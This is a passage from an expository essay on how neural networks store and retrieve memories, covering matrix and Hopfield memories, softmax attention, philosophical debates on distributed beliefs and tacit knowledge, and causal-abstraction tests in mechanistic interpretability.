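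Softmax attention, the operation inside a transformer's attention heads, works on a list of keys and values. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, multiplies it by a number β called the inverse temperature, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

aᵢ = exp(β kᵢ·q) / [exp(β k₁·q) + … + exp(β kₙ·q)]

The answer is a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ. With β = 10 and k₁ as the query, the exponentials for the pairs with k₁ and k₂ are e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026 and e⁶ ≈ 403, so attention returns about (0.982, 0.018). The keys still overlap by 0.6, but the unwanted value now makes up less than 2% of the answer.

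This depends heavily on β. Transformers normally set β to 1/√D, where D is the number of entries in a key. With two entries, β is about 0.71 and attention returns about (0.57, 0.43), a worse blend than the matrix gives. A trained model can compensate by producing longer keys and queries, which has the same effect as a higher β. But for a cue halfway between the two keys, attention returns (0.5, 0.5) at any β, even though the items have separate places in the list.

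Both memories have the same intended function, to return the value stored with a key.

| | One matrix | Softmax attention over a list |
|---|---|---|
| What the memory keeps | One table, the same size for any number of pairs | Every key and every value |
| Answer to k₁ | (1, 0.6) | (0.982, 0.018) when β = 10 |
| Effect of overlapping keys | In proportion to the overlap | Shrinks rapidly as β rises, if one key matches best |
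| Limit | Exact for at most d keys, then growing error | A longer list and a slower read with every pair |
| Deleting a pair | Subtract its outer product, given a record of the pair | Remove its entry |

If attention used the plain dot products as weights, without the exponential and the division, it would return (1, 0.6), and it would match the matrix for every other query too. Gershman and colleagues call this the dual form of the matrix memory. A list that keeps each item in its own place and a matrix that doesn't can therefore compute the same function, including the errors. An observer could not tell them apart by their answers, but might by their timing, since the list takes longer to read as it grows.

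Softmax attention is harder to get from a matrix because the exponential has to act on each dot product separately, and W preserves only their combined effect. Researchers can approximate softmax attention by converting the keys and queries into random features before storing the outer products. Sharp comparison is therefore easy with separate storage, though shared storage can approximate it.

Multiplying a cue by W returns the content stored with it, so this counts as retrieval whenever interference from the other items leaves that content recognisable. The retrieval step is an identifiable matrix multiplication, even though the items are not stored in separate places.

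### Hopfield networks

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network in which each stored pattern is its own key. In the usual notation, it has N units, each set to +1 or −1. The weight between units i and j is the sum of xᵢxⱼ over all the stored patterns x, which is the outer-product rule with keys equal to values, except that no unit connects to itself. To retrieve a pattern, a user sets the units to a damaged version of it. The units then update one at a time, each switching to +1 if its weighted input is positive and to −1 if it is negative. Hopfield defined an energy for the state s of the network,

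E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

and showed that no update can raise it. The network therefore has to settle, and if it holds few enough patterns, it usually settles at or near the one most like the cue.

Interference again limits how many patterns the network can store. When the network is in a stored pattern, each unit receives a signal of strength N that keeps it as it is, plus noise from the other patterns. For n random patterns, the noise is typically about √(nN). With 1,000 units and 100 patterns, the signal is 1,000 and the noise is about 316, so very few units flip. Adding patterns makes more units flip, and each wrong unit increases the noise for the rest. Hopfield estimated from simulations that the limit is about 0.15N patterns, and later theory gave about 0.14N. Past this limit, which Gershman and colleagues call the "memory cliff", recall collapses instead of declining gradually.

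A Hopfield network can also settle into a state that nobody stored, such as a mixture of three patterns, so settling is not enough for retrieval. A user who doesn't already know the patterns couldn't distinguish such a state from a successful recall.

In 2020, Hubert Ramsauer and co-authors published a version in which the units take continuous values. At each update, the network takes the dot product of its current state with every stored pattern, converts the results into weights with the softmax formula, and moves to the weighted average of the patterns. This is softmax attention with each pattern serving as both key and value. Transformers add learned matrices that produce separate queries, keys and values, and they apply the update once instead of repeating it until the state settles. Ramsauer and co-authors proved that the number of random patterns their network can retrieve grows exponentially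 with the number of units.

This link is exact, but the modern Hopfield network stores patterns differently from the 1982 network it is named after. The 1982 network merges all its patterns into one set of weights. The modern version compares the state with each pattern individually, so it has to keep every pattern. Its exponential capacity refers to how many patterns it can tell apart, and each one still takes up storage space.

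The link also doesn't show that an attention head retrieves anything. The same update can return one pattern, an average of several, or an average of all of them, depending on β and how far apart the patterns are. Ramsauer and co-authors found that the lower layers of BERT, an early language model, mostly averaged over very many patterns.

### Why keys and values should differ

Using the same pattern as key and value creates a conflict. Two birthday parties in the same room share most of their details, and an accurate memory should preserve that overlap. But retrieving one party without the other requires keys that differ. If each pattern is its own key, making the keys more distinct distorts the content.

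Gershman and colleagues argue that separate keys and values avoid this conflict, because keys can be optimised to tell items apart and values to preserve their content accurately. They compare keys to the index of a book, which helps readers find a subject but doesn't contain what the book says about it.

In a small simulation, researchers gave a model a set of key-value pairs, with two numbers in each key and each value, and assigned every pair to one of two classes. Given a key, the model had to return its class's feature vector, either (0, 1) or (1, 0). Training adjusted the keys and values together. The keys of the two classes moved to opposite quadrants of the plane, where softmax can easily separate them, while the values moved towards the two feature vectors. Three classes gave a similar result. The simulation shows that the best key for an item can look quite unlike its best value.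 It doesn't show that a network would develop separate keys and values on its own, because the researchers built that separation into the model.

They suggest that the human hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores keys and the neocortex stores values. In one experiment they cite, people learned where words appeared on a display. Over time, people became less likely to recall a location at all, but they recalled the remaining locations as precisely as before. That would make sense if the keys had become harder to match while the values stayed intact. People also take less time to judge whether they can answer a trivia question than to answer it, which could mean that they match a key before retrieving its value. The researchers call these connections speculative.

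Making keys more distinct limits generalization between similar items. When a network learned that chimpanzees like onions and inferred the same about gorillas, it relied on their similar patterns. In the matrix memory, the term v₂(k₂·q) produces this inference, but it also produces interference. The overlap helps if similar keys should have similar values and hurts if they shouldn't, as with phone numbers. Gershman and colleagues similarly argue that perfect matching is the wrong goal for a memory that also has to answer new questions. How distinct the keys should be therefore depends on what the memory is used for.

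### Does shared storage leave any separate memories?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that common sense treats memories as things people can lose one at a time. In their example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, a butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. The detective, Clouseau, believes that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying, and common sense assumes there is a fact about which one he used.

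Ramsey and colleagues call this view propositional modularity. It holds that beliefs are discrete states with meanings, and each can be active or idle on a given occasion. To show how a network could violate it, they trained one with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit on 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". Training stopped once the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

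Ramsey and colleagues could find no part of this network that represented a particular proposition, since each answer depended on many weights and each weight affected many answers. A second network, trained on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs", differed from the first in many scattered weights, and none of these differences corresponded to the added proposition. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether a stored proposition played a part in one of the network's answers. They left open whether human memory works like this, but claimed that if it does, there are no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

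The matrix memory supports their observation that items can lack places of their own, but it contradicts the idea that this alone makes it senseless to ask about an item's role. In the example with k₁ and k₂, the second pair contributes 0.6v₂ when the cue is k₁. It would contribute nothing if the keys were at right angles. Either way, the contribution is definite, although calculating it requires a record of the stored pairs.

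This reply doesn't apply directly to their network, because its hidden units transform their inputs nonlinearly. Part of the reply still applies, because of a theorem by Kazuki Irie and co-authors that Gershman and colleagues describe. When gradient descent trains a linear layer, the final weights equal the initial weights plus a sum of outer products, one for each training step. The key in each outer product is the layer's input at that step, and the value is an error signal. With a full training record, a researcher could therefore calculate how much the steps on "Dogs have fur" contribute to a hidden unit's input.

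This is far from a separate memory of dogs having fur. The nonlinear units mix the contributions before they reach the output. The error signal at each training step also depended on what the network had already learned from other propositions, so subtracting one proposition's contributions wouldn't give the same network as training without that proposition.

Gershman and colleagues tested such a decomposition on a network trained first to tell images of the digit 0 from the digit 1, then to tell T-shirts from trousers. Training on the clothing reduced its accuracy on the digits from about 99% to about 9%. Accuracy could fall below 50% because the network had four outputs and could mistake a digit for clothing. When the researchers multiplied the keys from the digit training by a constant, the network could classify digits again without retraining. The contribution of the digit training was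 evidently still in the shared weights, and they could amplify it selectively, but this was the contribution of a whole task, which is much coarser than a single fact.

Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding a hidden code with a discrete part for each proposition would seriously undermine their argument, but they think critics must show that such a code is likely. This is reasonable, but their network is a poor place to look for one because all 16 propositions follow from one regularity, that dogs and cats have fur, paws, fleas and legs but no scales, fins or gills, while fish are the reverse. The network also answered correctly that cats have legs and don't have scales, though it was trained on neither proposition. It may have learned something close to this regularity, just as a program can give office extensions by adding 4000 to the room number. In that case, there may never have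 been 16 memories to find. Arbitrary pairs, like the entries in a phone book, would have made a better test.

Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* reports and then criticises a different reply, from the philosopher Andy Clark. Clark accepts that individual beliefs must be able to cause actions but denies that each needs a separate state in the network. In his view, a belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. Somebody who sees a car crash and calls the emergency number wouldn't have called without believing that there had been a crash, but would have called without believing that cats have fur.

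Stich objects that the test fails when several beliefs could lead to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train had no effect.

This is a good objection to a test that looks only at the conclusion, but researchers can also measure the contributions inside a memory. In the linear matrix memory, an item's contribution depends only on the query and on its own key and value. Removing the belief about the train would leave the contribution of the belief about the hotel unchanged, so a single read of the matrix could not reproduce Stich's case. Softmax attention can reproduce it. With the cue k₁ and β = 10, the second pair has a weight of 0.018, and deleting the first pair raises that weight to 1. The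 second pair is nearly idle until the first is removed, and the original weights already show which pair was active. The main difference from common sense is that an item can be more or less idle.

The mathematics therefore supports Clark's conclusion more than it supports his test, because it can assign roles to individual items without giving them separate places, at least in memories where researchers know the keys and values. It is a separate question whether the absence of discrete memories would show that people have no beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* compares that inference to denying that tables exist because quantum physics doesn't vindicate our ordinary view of them. Stich himself came to suspect that "beliefs don't exist" is neither true nor false.

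### Does computation need a memory with addresses?

The psychologist C. R. Gallistel starts with what animals demonstrably remember and concludes that neuroscientists have the wrong theory of storage. In their 2009 book, *Memory and the Computational Brain*, he and Adam Philip King argued that a brain, like a computer, needs a memory that it can write to and later read by address. Without one, they argued, it could not combine facts learned at different times in ways that nobody could have wired in beforehand.

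Gallistel (2021), in *The physical basis of memory*, illustrates the argument with desert ants. An ant searching for food can wander for more than an hour and cover over 1,200 metres. It keeps a running total of its steps and their directions, which gives its current position relative to the nest. When it finds food, Gallistel argues, it copies this position into another memory location. It also reverses the position to calculate a direct course home, which would be wrong if the memory leaked even slightly.

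Gallistel thinks associations can't do this job because an association isn't a fact. If we know only that JA is associated with BP, we can't tell whether they are towns, a solvent and its solution, or joint owners of a carwash. If we know that JA is BP's former wife, we can draw many conclusions. He infers that the brain stores facts in molecules, using a code it can read back, and that neuroscientists are wrong to look for memories in the connections between neurons.

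Critics reply that changeable connections can themselves serve as a memory that a brain writes to and reads. Under the outer-product rule, for example, the key can stand for "food" and the value can be the ant's position, say (−120, 85) in metres. Adding their outer product to the weights stores the position, and cueing with "food" later retrieves it. Changing both signs then gives the route back to the nest. The memory could also store a relation by including it in the key, so that "JA, former husband" retrieves BP. Gallistel's complaint applies to a single link between two units, whose only property is its strength, but not to a matrix that links whole patterns.

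The mathematics does support Gallistel's concern about precision. Suppose the memory also holds another location, (500, 0), whose key overlaps with "food" by 0.1. The answer to "food" becomes (−70, 85), which is wrong by 50 metres. If the possible answers were a short list of words, a later step could correct the error by choosing the nearest word. This doesn't work for locations, because any pair of numbers could be right. A numbered cell in a computer returns its contents without this kind of error.

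Networks can reduce the problem by cleaning up the key before reading the value. Gershman and colleagues describe two models, MESH and Vector-HaSH, in which a noisy cue settles to the nearest of a large set of fixed, well-separated internal states, which then serves as an address. When overloaded, the models degrade gradually instead of failing abruptly. They come close to the addressable memory that Gallistel and King asked for, while still storing content in connections. The mathematics refutes the claim that connections can't store facts, but it doesn't show that brains use them this way, because how real neurons might implement a key-value memory remains an open question.

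### Tacit knowledge

For language models, the corresponding dispute is about whether a model has any knowledge beyond its ability to answer correctly. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) presents a standard connectionist view, in which a theory made of explicit rules describes an idealised part of a network's behaviour. On this view, the behaviour doesn't result from the network knowing the rules, even tacitly.

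The philosopher Martin Davies asked in the same year what tacit knowledge would require. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) places his answer between conforming to a rule and having explicit knowledge of it. A system conforms to a rule if its outputs match the rule, however it produces them. It has explicit knowledge if it consults a stored statement of the rule. Tacit knowledge involves no stored statement, but a structure inside the system must produce the matching outputs.

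Davies set three conditions. The first, semantic description, requires inputs and outputs to have meanings, as the words a language model processes do. The main condition, causal systematicity, is that if several inputs lead to outputs for the same reason, one common mechanism should be responsible for all of them. For example, a model might complete many different sentences about the location of the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". It meets this condition if all those completions depend on a shared internal factor, and fails it if it has memorised each sentence separately. The remaining condition, syntactic structure, requires the inputs to share some internal property that engages the common mechanism.

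Davies denied that networks with distributed representations meet this last condition. A network's pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from its pattern in "a cup of coffee". He argued that without a property common to all the patterns, nothing guarantees that they engage the same mechanism.

This argument leaves out a property that the matrix memory uses, the dot product of a cue with a key. Suppose an item's key is (0.6, 0.8), and two contexts produce the cues (1, 0.5) and (0.2, 1.1). The cues differ in both entries, but each has a dot product of 1 with the key, so the item contributes the same to both answers. Patterns can therefore share a property that engages a common mechanism even if no single unit has the same activation in all of them. Distributed representation doesn't rule out tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.

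Budding instead weakens the condition, arguing that it is enough for a model to map inputs with similar meanings to nearby vectors, which the model then processes in similar ways. She attributes this mapping to the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector, and says these vectors include information about context. In a standard transformer, however, vectors gain information about context only through attention in later layers, so her argument has to rest on the vectors in those layers.

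In a linear memory, nearby cues get nearby answers, but this guarantee is also weaker than Budding needs. A question about the capital of Peru might well be closer to the same question about Chile than to an unusual paraphrase of itself. A memory that sorted questions by distance would then group the wrong ones. Paraphrases need to agree along the directions that the keys pick out, and a model could meet that condition for some facts but not others.

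Budding's evidence for causal systematicity comes from experiments in which Kevin Meng and co-authors edited a fact in a language model. The change usually carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated facts unchanged. She calls this evidence compelling but preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over to paraphrases or altered other facts, and she notes that the common factors may not have sharp boundaries in a network with distributed representations.

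The mathematics of a matrix memory leads us to expect such imperfections. An outer product vkᵀ can serve as a common factor for every paraphrase that overlaps with k, but it also responds to any other cue that overlaps with k. Read strictly, Davies's main condition requires that the factor for one fact play no part in any other, which is possible only if the keys are at right angles. A memory with overlapping keys can meet the condition only approximately. The matrix memory therefore supports Budding's claim that a language model could have tacit knowledge of a fact without storing that fact separately. It can't establish that a particular model has such knowledge, because the same answers could come from many separately memorised sentences.

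## How can one test whether a network performs a given retrieval computation?

A language model that completes "Ann has the pen, Bob has the cup. Bob has the" with "cup" may have looked Bob up in the text, but it could also produce the right word without doing so. If each prompt uses two different names from a list of ten and two different objects from another list of ten, and the last sentence can begin with either name, there are 10 × 9 × 10 × 9 × 2 = 16,200 possible prompts. A system with enough storage could hold an answer for each complete prompt.

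An eleventh name would expose that system, but more queries can't distinguish every pair of systems. The list and the matrix in the previous section can give the same answer to every query, errors included. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two standards of explanation. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. To support the claim that a network contains a retrieval step, an explanation must be explanatorily faithful.

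*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines precisely when a network's steps match those of a proposed algorithm. It treats both as causal models and requires that intervening on one have the same effect as intervening on the other.

### The lookup as a causal model

A causal model consists of variables and mechanisms. Each variable has a set of possible values, and its mechanism is a function that computes its value from those of other variables. To run the model, one starts with the variables that depend on nothing else and works forward.

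For the pen-and-cup prompt, the inputs are the two names, the two objects and the name in the question. The proposed lookup adds three variables:

- The query is the name in the question.
- The address is the number of the clause whose name matches the query.
- The value is the object in the clause at that address, and the model outputs it.

For the prompt about Bob, the query is Bob, the address is 2 and the value is "cup".

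An intervention changes a mechanism. The simplest kind, a hard intervention, replaces it with a constant. If we fix the address at 1, the value becomes "pen", while the query is still Bob because it doesn't depend on the address.

Nobody knows in advance which activations would represent "address 1" in a trained network, so an interchange intervention takes them from another run. The researcher runs the network on a source prompt and records the activations of one part, then runs it on a base prompt with the recorded activations in place of that part's usual ones. If that part holds the address, the network should now use the source prompt's address with the base prompt's names and objects.

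With the prompt about Bob as the base, two sources are enough to tell the three variables apart. Both list the people in the opposite order.

| Source prompt | Predicted answer if the query moves | If the address moves | If the value moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bob has the key, Ann has the map. Ann has the" | pen | cup | map |
| "Bob has the key, Ann has the map. Bob has the" | cup | pen | key |

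The most informative prediction is "pen", because the network must combine something from the source with the contents of the base to produce it. "Pen" is neither the base's normal answer nor a word in the source, so a part that only carries the source's answer can't produce it.

A system with 16,200 stored answers fails this test. Suppose its internal state is the prompt's line number in its table. Moving the line number from the source brings over the source's answer, "map" or "key", and never "pen". However, this system passes the test for the value, which predicts "map" and "key". Any late part of a network that holds the finished answer would also pass, so passing the value test alone is no evidence of a lookup.

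The address test distinguishes between systems that retrieve in different ways. If we copy the attention weights over a list from one prompt to another, they pick out the entry in the same position in the new list. A matrix that stores each name with its object, but not their order, maps the name directly to the object. It could pass the query and value tests, but it would have no state that passes the address test.

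Networks seldom pass such tests every time, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). This is the share of interventions after which the network gives the answer that the causal model predicts:

IIA = matching answers / interventions tried

The choice of prompts affects how to read this number. If half the sources have the same address as the base, the model predicts no change for that half, so a part of the network that has no effect on the answer would score 50%.

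### Matching a network to an algorithm

Interchange interventions are a practical test for a more general condition. Let L be the network, H the proposed algorithm and i an intervention on the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard use one function, τ, to translate the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and another, ω, to translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. They require that

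τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

for every intervention that ω covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and carry it out on the algorithm. If an intervention on the network amounts to setting the address to 1, the network must end up in a state that translates to "query Bob, address 1, value pen". This asks for more than the right output, since the query must also stay at Bob. IIA usually checks only the output.

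A constructive abstraction is the most direct way to satisfy the condition. It assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons and a rule for translating the group's activations into the variable's value. The groups cannot overlap, but some neurons can remain unassigned.

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a task that psychologists have used to study abstract thought in children and animals. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. In their small hand-built network, one unit subtracts the first pair's second number from its first, another subtracts the first from the second, and both replace negative results with zero. The two units have equal activations only when the numbers are equal, so together they represent the variable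 "the first pair matches". Another two units do the same for the second pair.

Training rarely produces such a tidy arrangement, because networks tend to learn distributed representations in which each neuron takes part in several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a network of two hidden units that should output "true" only if both its inputs are 1. Rounded to two places, the units compute

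h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and the output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

Suppose we propose that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second. To test this, we run the network on a base input, (0, 1), and a source input, (1, 1), then rerun the base with h₁ set to its value from the source run. The same swap in the algorithm gives it two 1s, so it should output "true". In the network, h₁ is now 0.60 and h₂ is still 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and the proposal fails.

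But the hidden units contain the two inputs rotated by 20°, so each input is encoded along a direction that involves both units. If we undo the rotation, replace the first coordinate and rotate back, we get h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true", as predicted.

Geiger, Harding and Icard call such a change of coordinates a translation. It reversibly redescribes the network's state, much as two numbers can be given by their sum and difference. They define implementation as abstraction under translation, which means that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some allowed translation of the network. The definition does not specify which translations to allow.

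### A structure that appeared after a rotation

For real networks, researchers have to find the rotation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed distributed alignment search to do this. It multiplies a layer's activations by a rotation matrix and reserves some of the new coordinates for each variable in the algorithm. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the remaining coordinates are set aside for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour. The method swaps the reserved coordinates between two runs, reverses the rotation and compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction. Training then adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatches, while the network's weights stay fixed.

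Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the method to a trained network that perfectly solved the task with two pairs of objects. They first looked for groups of neurons that held the two matching results. The best IIA from an exhaustive search was 0.60 in the first hidden layer, and the best alignment restricted to individual neurons reached 0.73. After a learned rotation, IIA was 1.00. An algorithm that only stored the identity of the first object scored about 0.5 everywhere they looked, no better than guessing.

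These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the same data the researchers used to find the rotation. But they show that a search limited to groups of neurons can miss an algorithm the network follows.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tried to split the coordinates for "the first pair matches" further, to find a part that held the identity of the first object. This failed, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.5, so those coordinates encoded a relation the network had computed, not the identities of the objects.

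The same check gave a different result for a BERT language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some sentence pairs differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A variable for whether one word implied the other reached an IIA of 1.00, but its coordinates split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. The model could therefore have been carrying both words forward and comparing them later.

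The address test has a similar weakness. Suppose part of the network holds the two names in order, along with the name in the question. If we copy all three names into the base from a source whose question is about Bob, the later layers will match Bob to the first position and return the base's first object, "pen". The copied names pass the address test even though the network hasn't yet matched the name in the question to a position. To claim that the address already exists at this layer, a researcher must also show that the coordinates don't split into separate names.

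### Does that part of the network represent an address?

Calling some activations "the address" implies that they are about something, namely a position in the text. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for claims of this kind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi restate them as tests on activations:

- Information: the activations vary with the property. For the address, a simple classifier should be able to read off the clause number from them.
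- Use: the network relies on that information. If a researcher removes it, the network should answer less accurately.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property. If a researcher inserts "address 1" into the prompt about Bob, the network should answer as if Bob were in the first clause.

The possibility of error is harder to establish than the other two. Suppose a network answers correctly except when both names start with the same letter, in which case it always reads the first clause. Under the lookup model, it misrepresents the address for "Ben has the pen, Bob has the cup. Bob has the". But a longer algorithm with an extra rule for matching initials would fit the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network would make no mistakes about the address. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer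 a simpler algorithm to a more accurate one.

A full trace of the network, a record of every weight and activation in a run, is at the far end of this scale. Researchers can always obtain one, because they can read and recompute all these numbers exactly. The network is also trivially an abstraction of itself, so it would score 100% on any interchange test. Yet the trace explains very little about retrieval. It lists every multiplication that led to "cup", but we can't use it to predict what will happen if someone asks about Ann without running the network again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe networks as a case where knowing the parts completely has not led people to understand the whole. In their view, a good explanation compresses the observations in a form that helps people understand them. Compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file compresses its contents without explaining them.

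### Can any system count as performing a lookup?

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that simple definitions of computation make the idea trivial. Suppose a system computes whatever its successive states can be mapped onto. We could then label three successive states of a rock warming in the sun "query Bob", "address 2" and "value cup", and the rock would count as having looked up Bob's possession.

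Causal abstraction rules out this particular trick because the labels cover only what the rock did, whereas the lookup also specifies what would have happened had the question been about Ann. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a similar reply to the triviality arguments in the 1990s. He required the system to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and influence each other in the same way.

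However, the problem returns if the translation is flexible enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for the task with two pairs of objects. One part determines whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No part computes whether the second pair matches, but we can infer it, because the second pair matches exactly when the first result and the final answer agree. If we redescribe the circuit with this derived quantity as one of its variables, it satisfies the definition for the original algorithm. But a simple change to the algorithm then corresponds to an awkward change to the circuit. For example, to set the first result to "match", we have to fix the output of one part and rewire another.

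Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, a network implements every algorithm for its task if we allow any reversible translation. The set of possible inputs must be countable, and no two inputs may produce the same activations in any layer. For every possible output, each layer must have some activations that lead to it. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must solve the task.

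Roughly, this is because the translation between activations and variables can itself perform the retrieval computation. If every prompt produces different activations in a layer, a complicated enough function can compute the query, address and value from those activations and put each in its own coordinates. After a swap, the function can convert the coordinates back into activations that produce the required answer, because for every answer there are activations in that layer that produce it.

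Sutter and colleagues tested whether such translations can be learned. They used the Pythia language models and prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With non-linear translations, IIA reached 100% even for models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they don't solve the task.

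Linear translations, the kind that Geiger, Wu and colleagues had used, gave more sensible results. The largest model in the experiment, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. Under a linear translation, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Under the most complex translation, IIA was near perfect throughout training.

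### Which translations to allow

One response is to allow only linear translations, because later parts of a network can easily use information that a linear function can extract. Many studies of language models have found variables this way. But Sutter and colleagues point out that this restriction assumes something about how networks store information. Tests that rely on this assumption can't also show that it is true. Linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may partly learn the task.

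Some networks store items non-linearly. Róbert Csordás and co-authors trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of a vector encoded which symbol the network had stored, and its length encoded the symbol's position in the sequence. A search with linear translations might miss this memory. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable encoded non-linearly in a large pretrained language model, although some variables needed more than one dimension. They also cite 2026 papers by Karkada and by Wurgaft, each with co-authors, as evidence that researchers will have to handle more complex geometries.

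On many accounts of representation, activations represent something because of their role in the computation. We would therefore need to know what the network computes before we could tell what it represents, and a different translation would assign the same activations a different role. This makes it hard to choose between translations by allowing only those that pick out something the network really represents.

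Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep their definition. Any translation that passes the test provides control over the network, in the sense that it specifies which change to make for each desired effect. But they argue that not every such translation explains the network, because an explanation should help people predict what the network will do with new inputs. Researchers see only a sample of the network's behaviour and often can't say exactly what a task includes. A description that works only for the prompts used to construct it doesn't help them predict how the network will respond to others.

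Sutter and colleagues provide some support for this reply. Their translations worked for new prompts made from familiar names, but IIA was low when they found a translation with one set of names and tested it with another. An ordinary split into training and test prompts had not revealed this. In the pen-and-cup test, a researcher should therefore find the rotation with some names and objects and check it with others, then perhaps with three people or a reworded question. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that Jing Huang and co-authors had this kind of success. Huang's team used linear translations to locate the variables a model used to determine whether a price lay between two numbers. These variables helped predict how the model would perform after changes such as a different currency.

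Geiger, Harding and Icard also stress that Sutter and colleagues had difficulty learning the translations that the theorem guarantees. This was true for only one algorithm, which stored the identity of the first object and stayed at about 50% accuracy even with non-linear translations. For the others, learning worked well enough to give a researcher false confidence. Their reply therefore depends on testing each translation on unfamiliar inputs.

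*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a fuller statement of the theory, warns against "just-so" stories that have no connection to a model's inner workings. The theorem shows that such a story can pass every interchange test on familiar prompts.

### Several explanations for one network

Even without exotic translations, one network can match incompatible algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to check every group of neurons. It had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute XOR in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or checking separately for each of the two cases where only one is true.

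They tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect IIA, with some for each algorithm. They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for subnetworks that could compute XOR on their own and then interpreting their units as logical operations. They found 85 such subnetworks, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 when the researchers started from an algorithm, and from 38 to 910,000 when they started from a subnetwork. Training one network to compute several logical functions reduced the number, but adding functions beyond four did not clearly reduce it further.

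Many of these explanations differ only in which neurons they assign to the algorithm, but Méloux and colleagues still count them as incompatible. This difference matters for the claim that a stored item has its own location, but much less for the claim that the network performs a lookup. The XOR result is more worrying where the explanations propose different algorithms.

The task also allows very few distinct interchanges. Apart from noise, it has four possible inputs, and so only 16 pairs of base and source. The 16,200 pen-and-cup prompts give over 262 million pairs, so an incorrect algorithm has many more chances to make a wrong prediction. This is a reason to expect fewer competing algorithms to pass the test, though a larger network also has more neurons that could support them. Méloux and colleagues reply to such arguments that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models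 has to demonstrate it.

They leave open whether we need a unique explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Several explanations may work equally well for someone who only wants to predict or control a network. But someone who wants to know whether a model finds Bob by his position or by his name can't accept both answers for the same step.

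### A patch that opens an unused path

An intervention can also produce the predicted answer by a route that the network doesn't normally take. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examine interventions that move activations along a single direction v, a vector of length 1. If a is the activation from the source and b the activation from the base, the intervention replaces b with

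b + (v·a − v·b)v

Everything at right angles to v stays the same.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates, with values a = (1, 0) for the source prompt and b = (−1, 0) for the base prompt. Later layers don't use the first coordinate, so copying it from the source to the base has no effect. The second coordinate would change the answer if it rose to 1, but copying it also has no effect because it is 0 for both prompts.

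Intervening along the direction halfway between them, v = (1, 1)/√2, adds (1, 1) to b and gives (0, 1), because v·a − v·b = √2. This raises the second coordinate to 1 and changes the answer. The intervention has used the first coordinate, which nothing reads, to activate the second, which neither prompt uses. If the first coordinate happened to track the address, this result would wrongly look like the discovery of an address variable.

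Makelov and colleagues found such a case in a language model that had to work out which of two people received something. They searched one feed-forward layer for the best direction and found one that seemed to encode the position of a name, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that such cases are especially likely in feed-forward layers, because the next table of weights ignores many directions in their activations. The same effect can make it look as if a fact was stored in the weights someone edited, which is a problem for the studies of stored facts discussed later.

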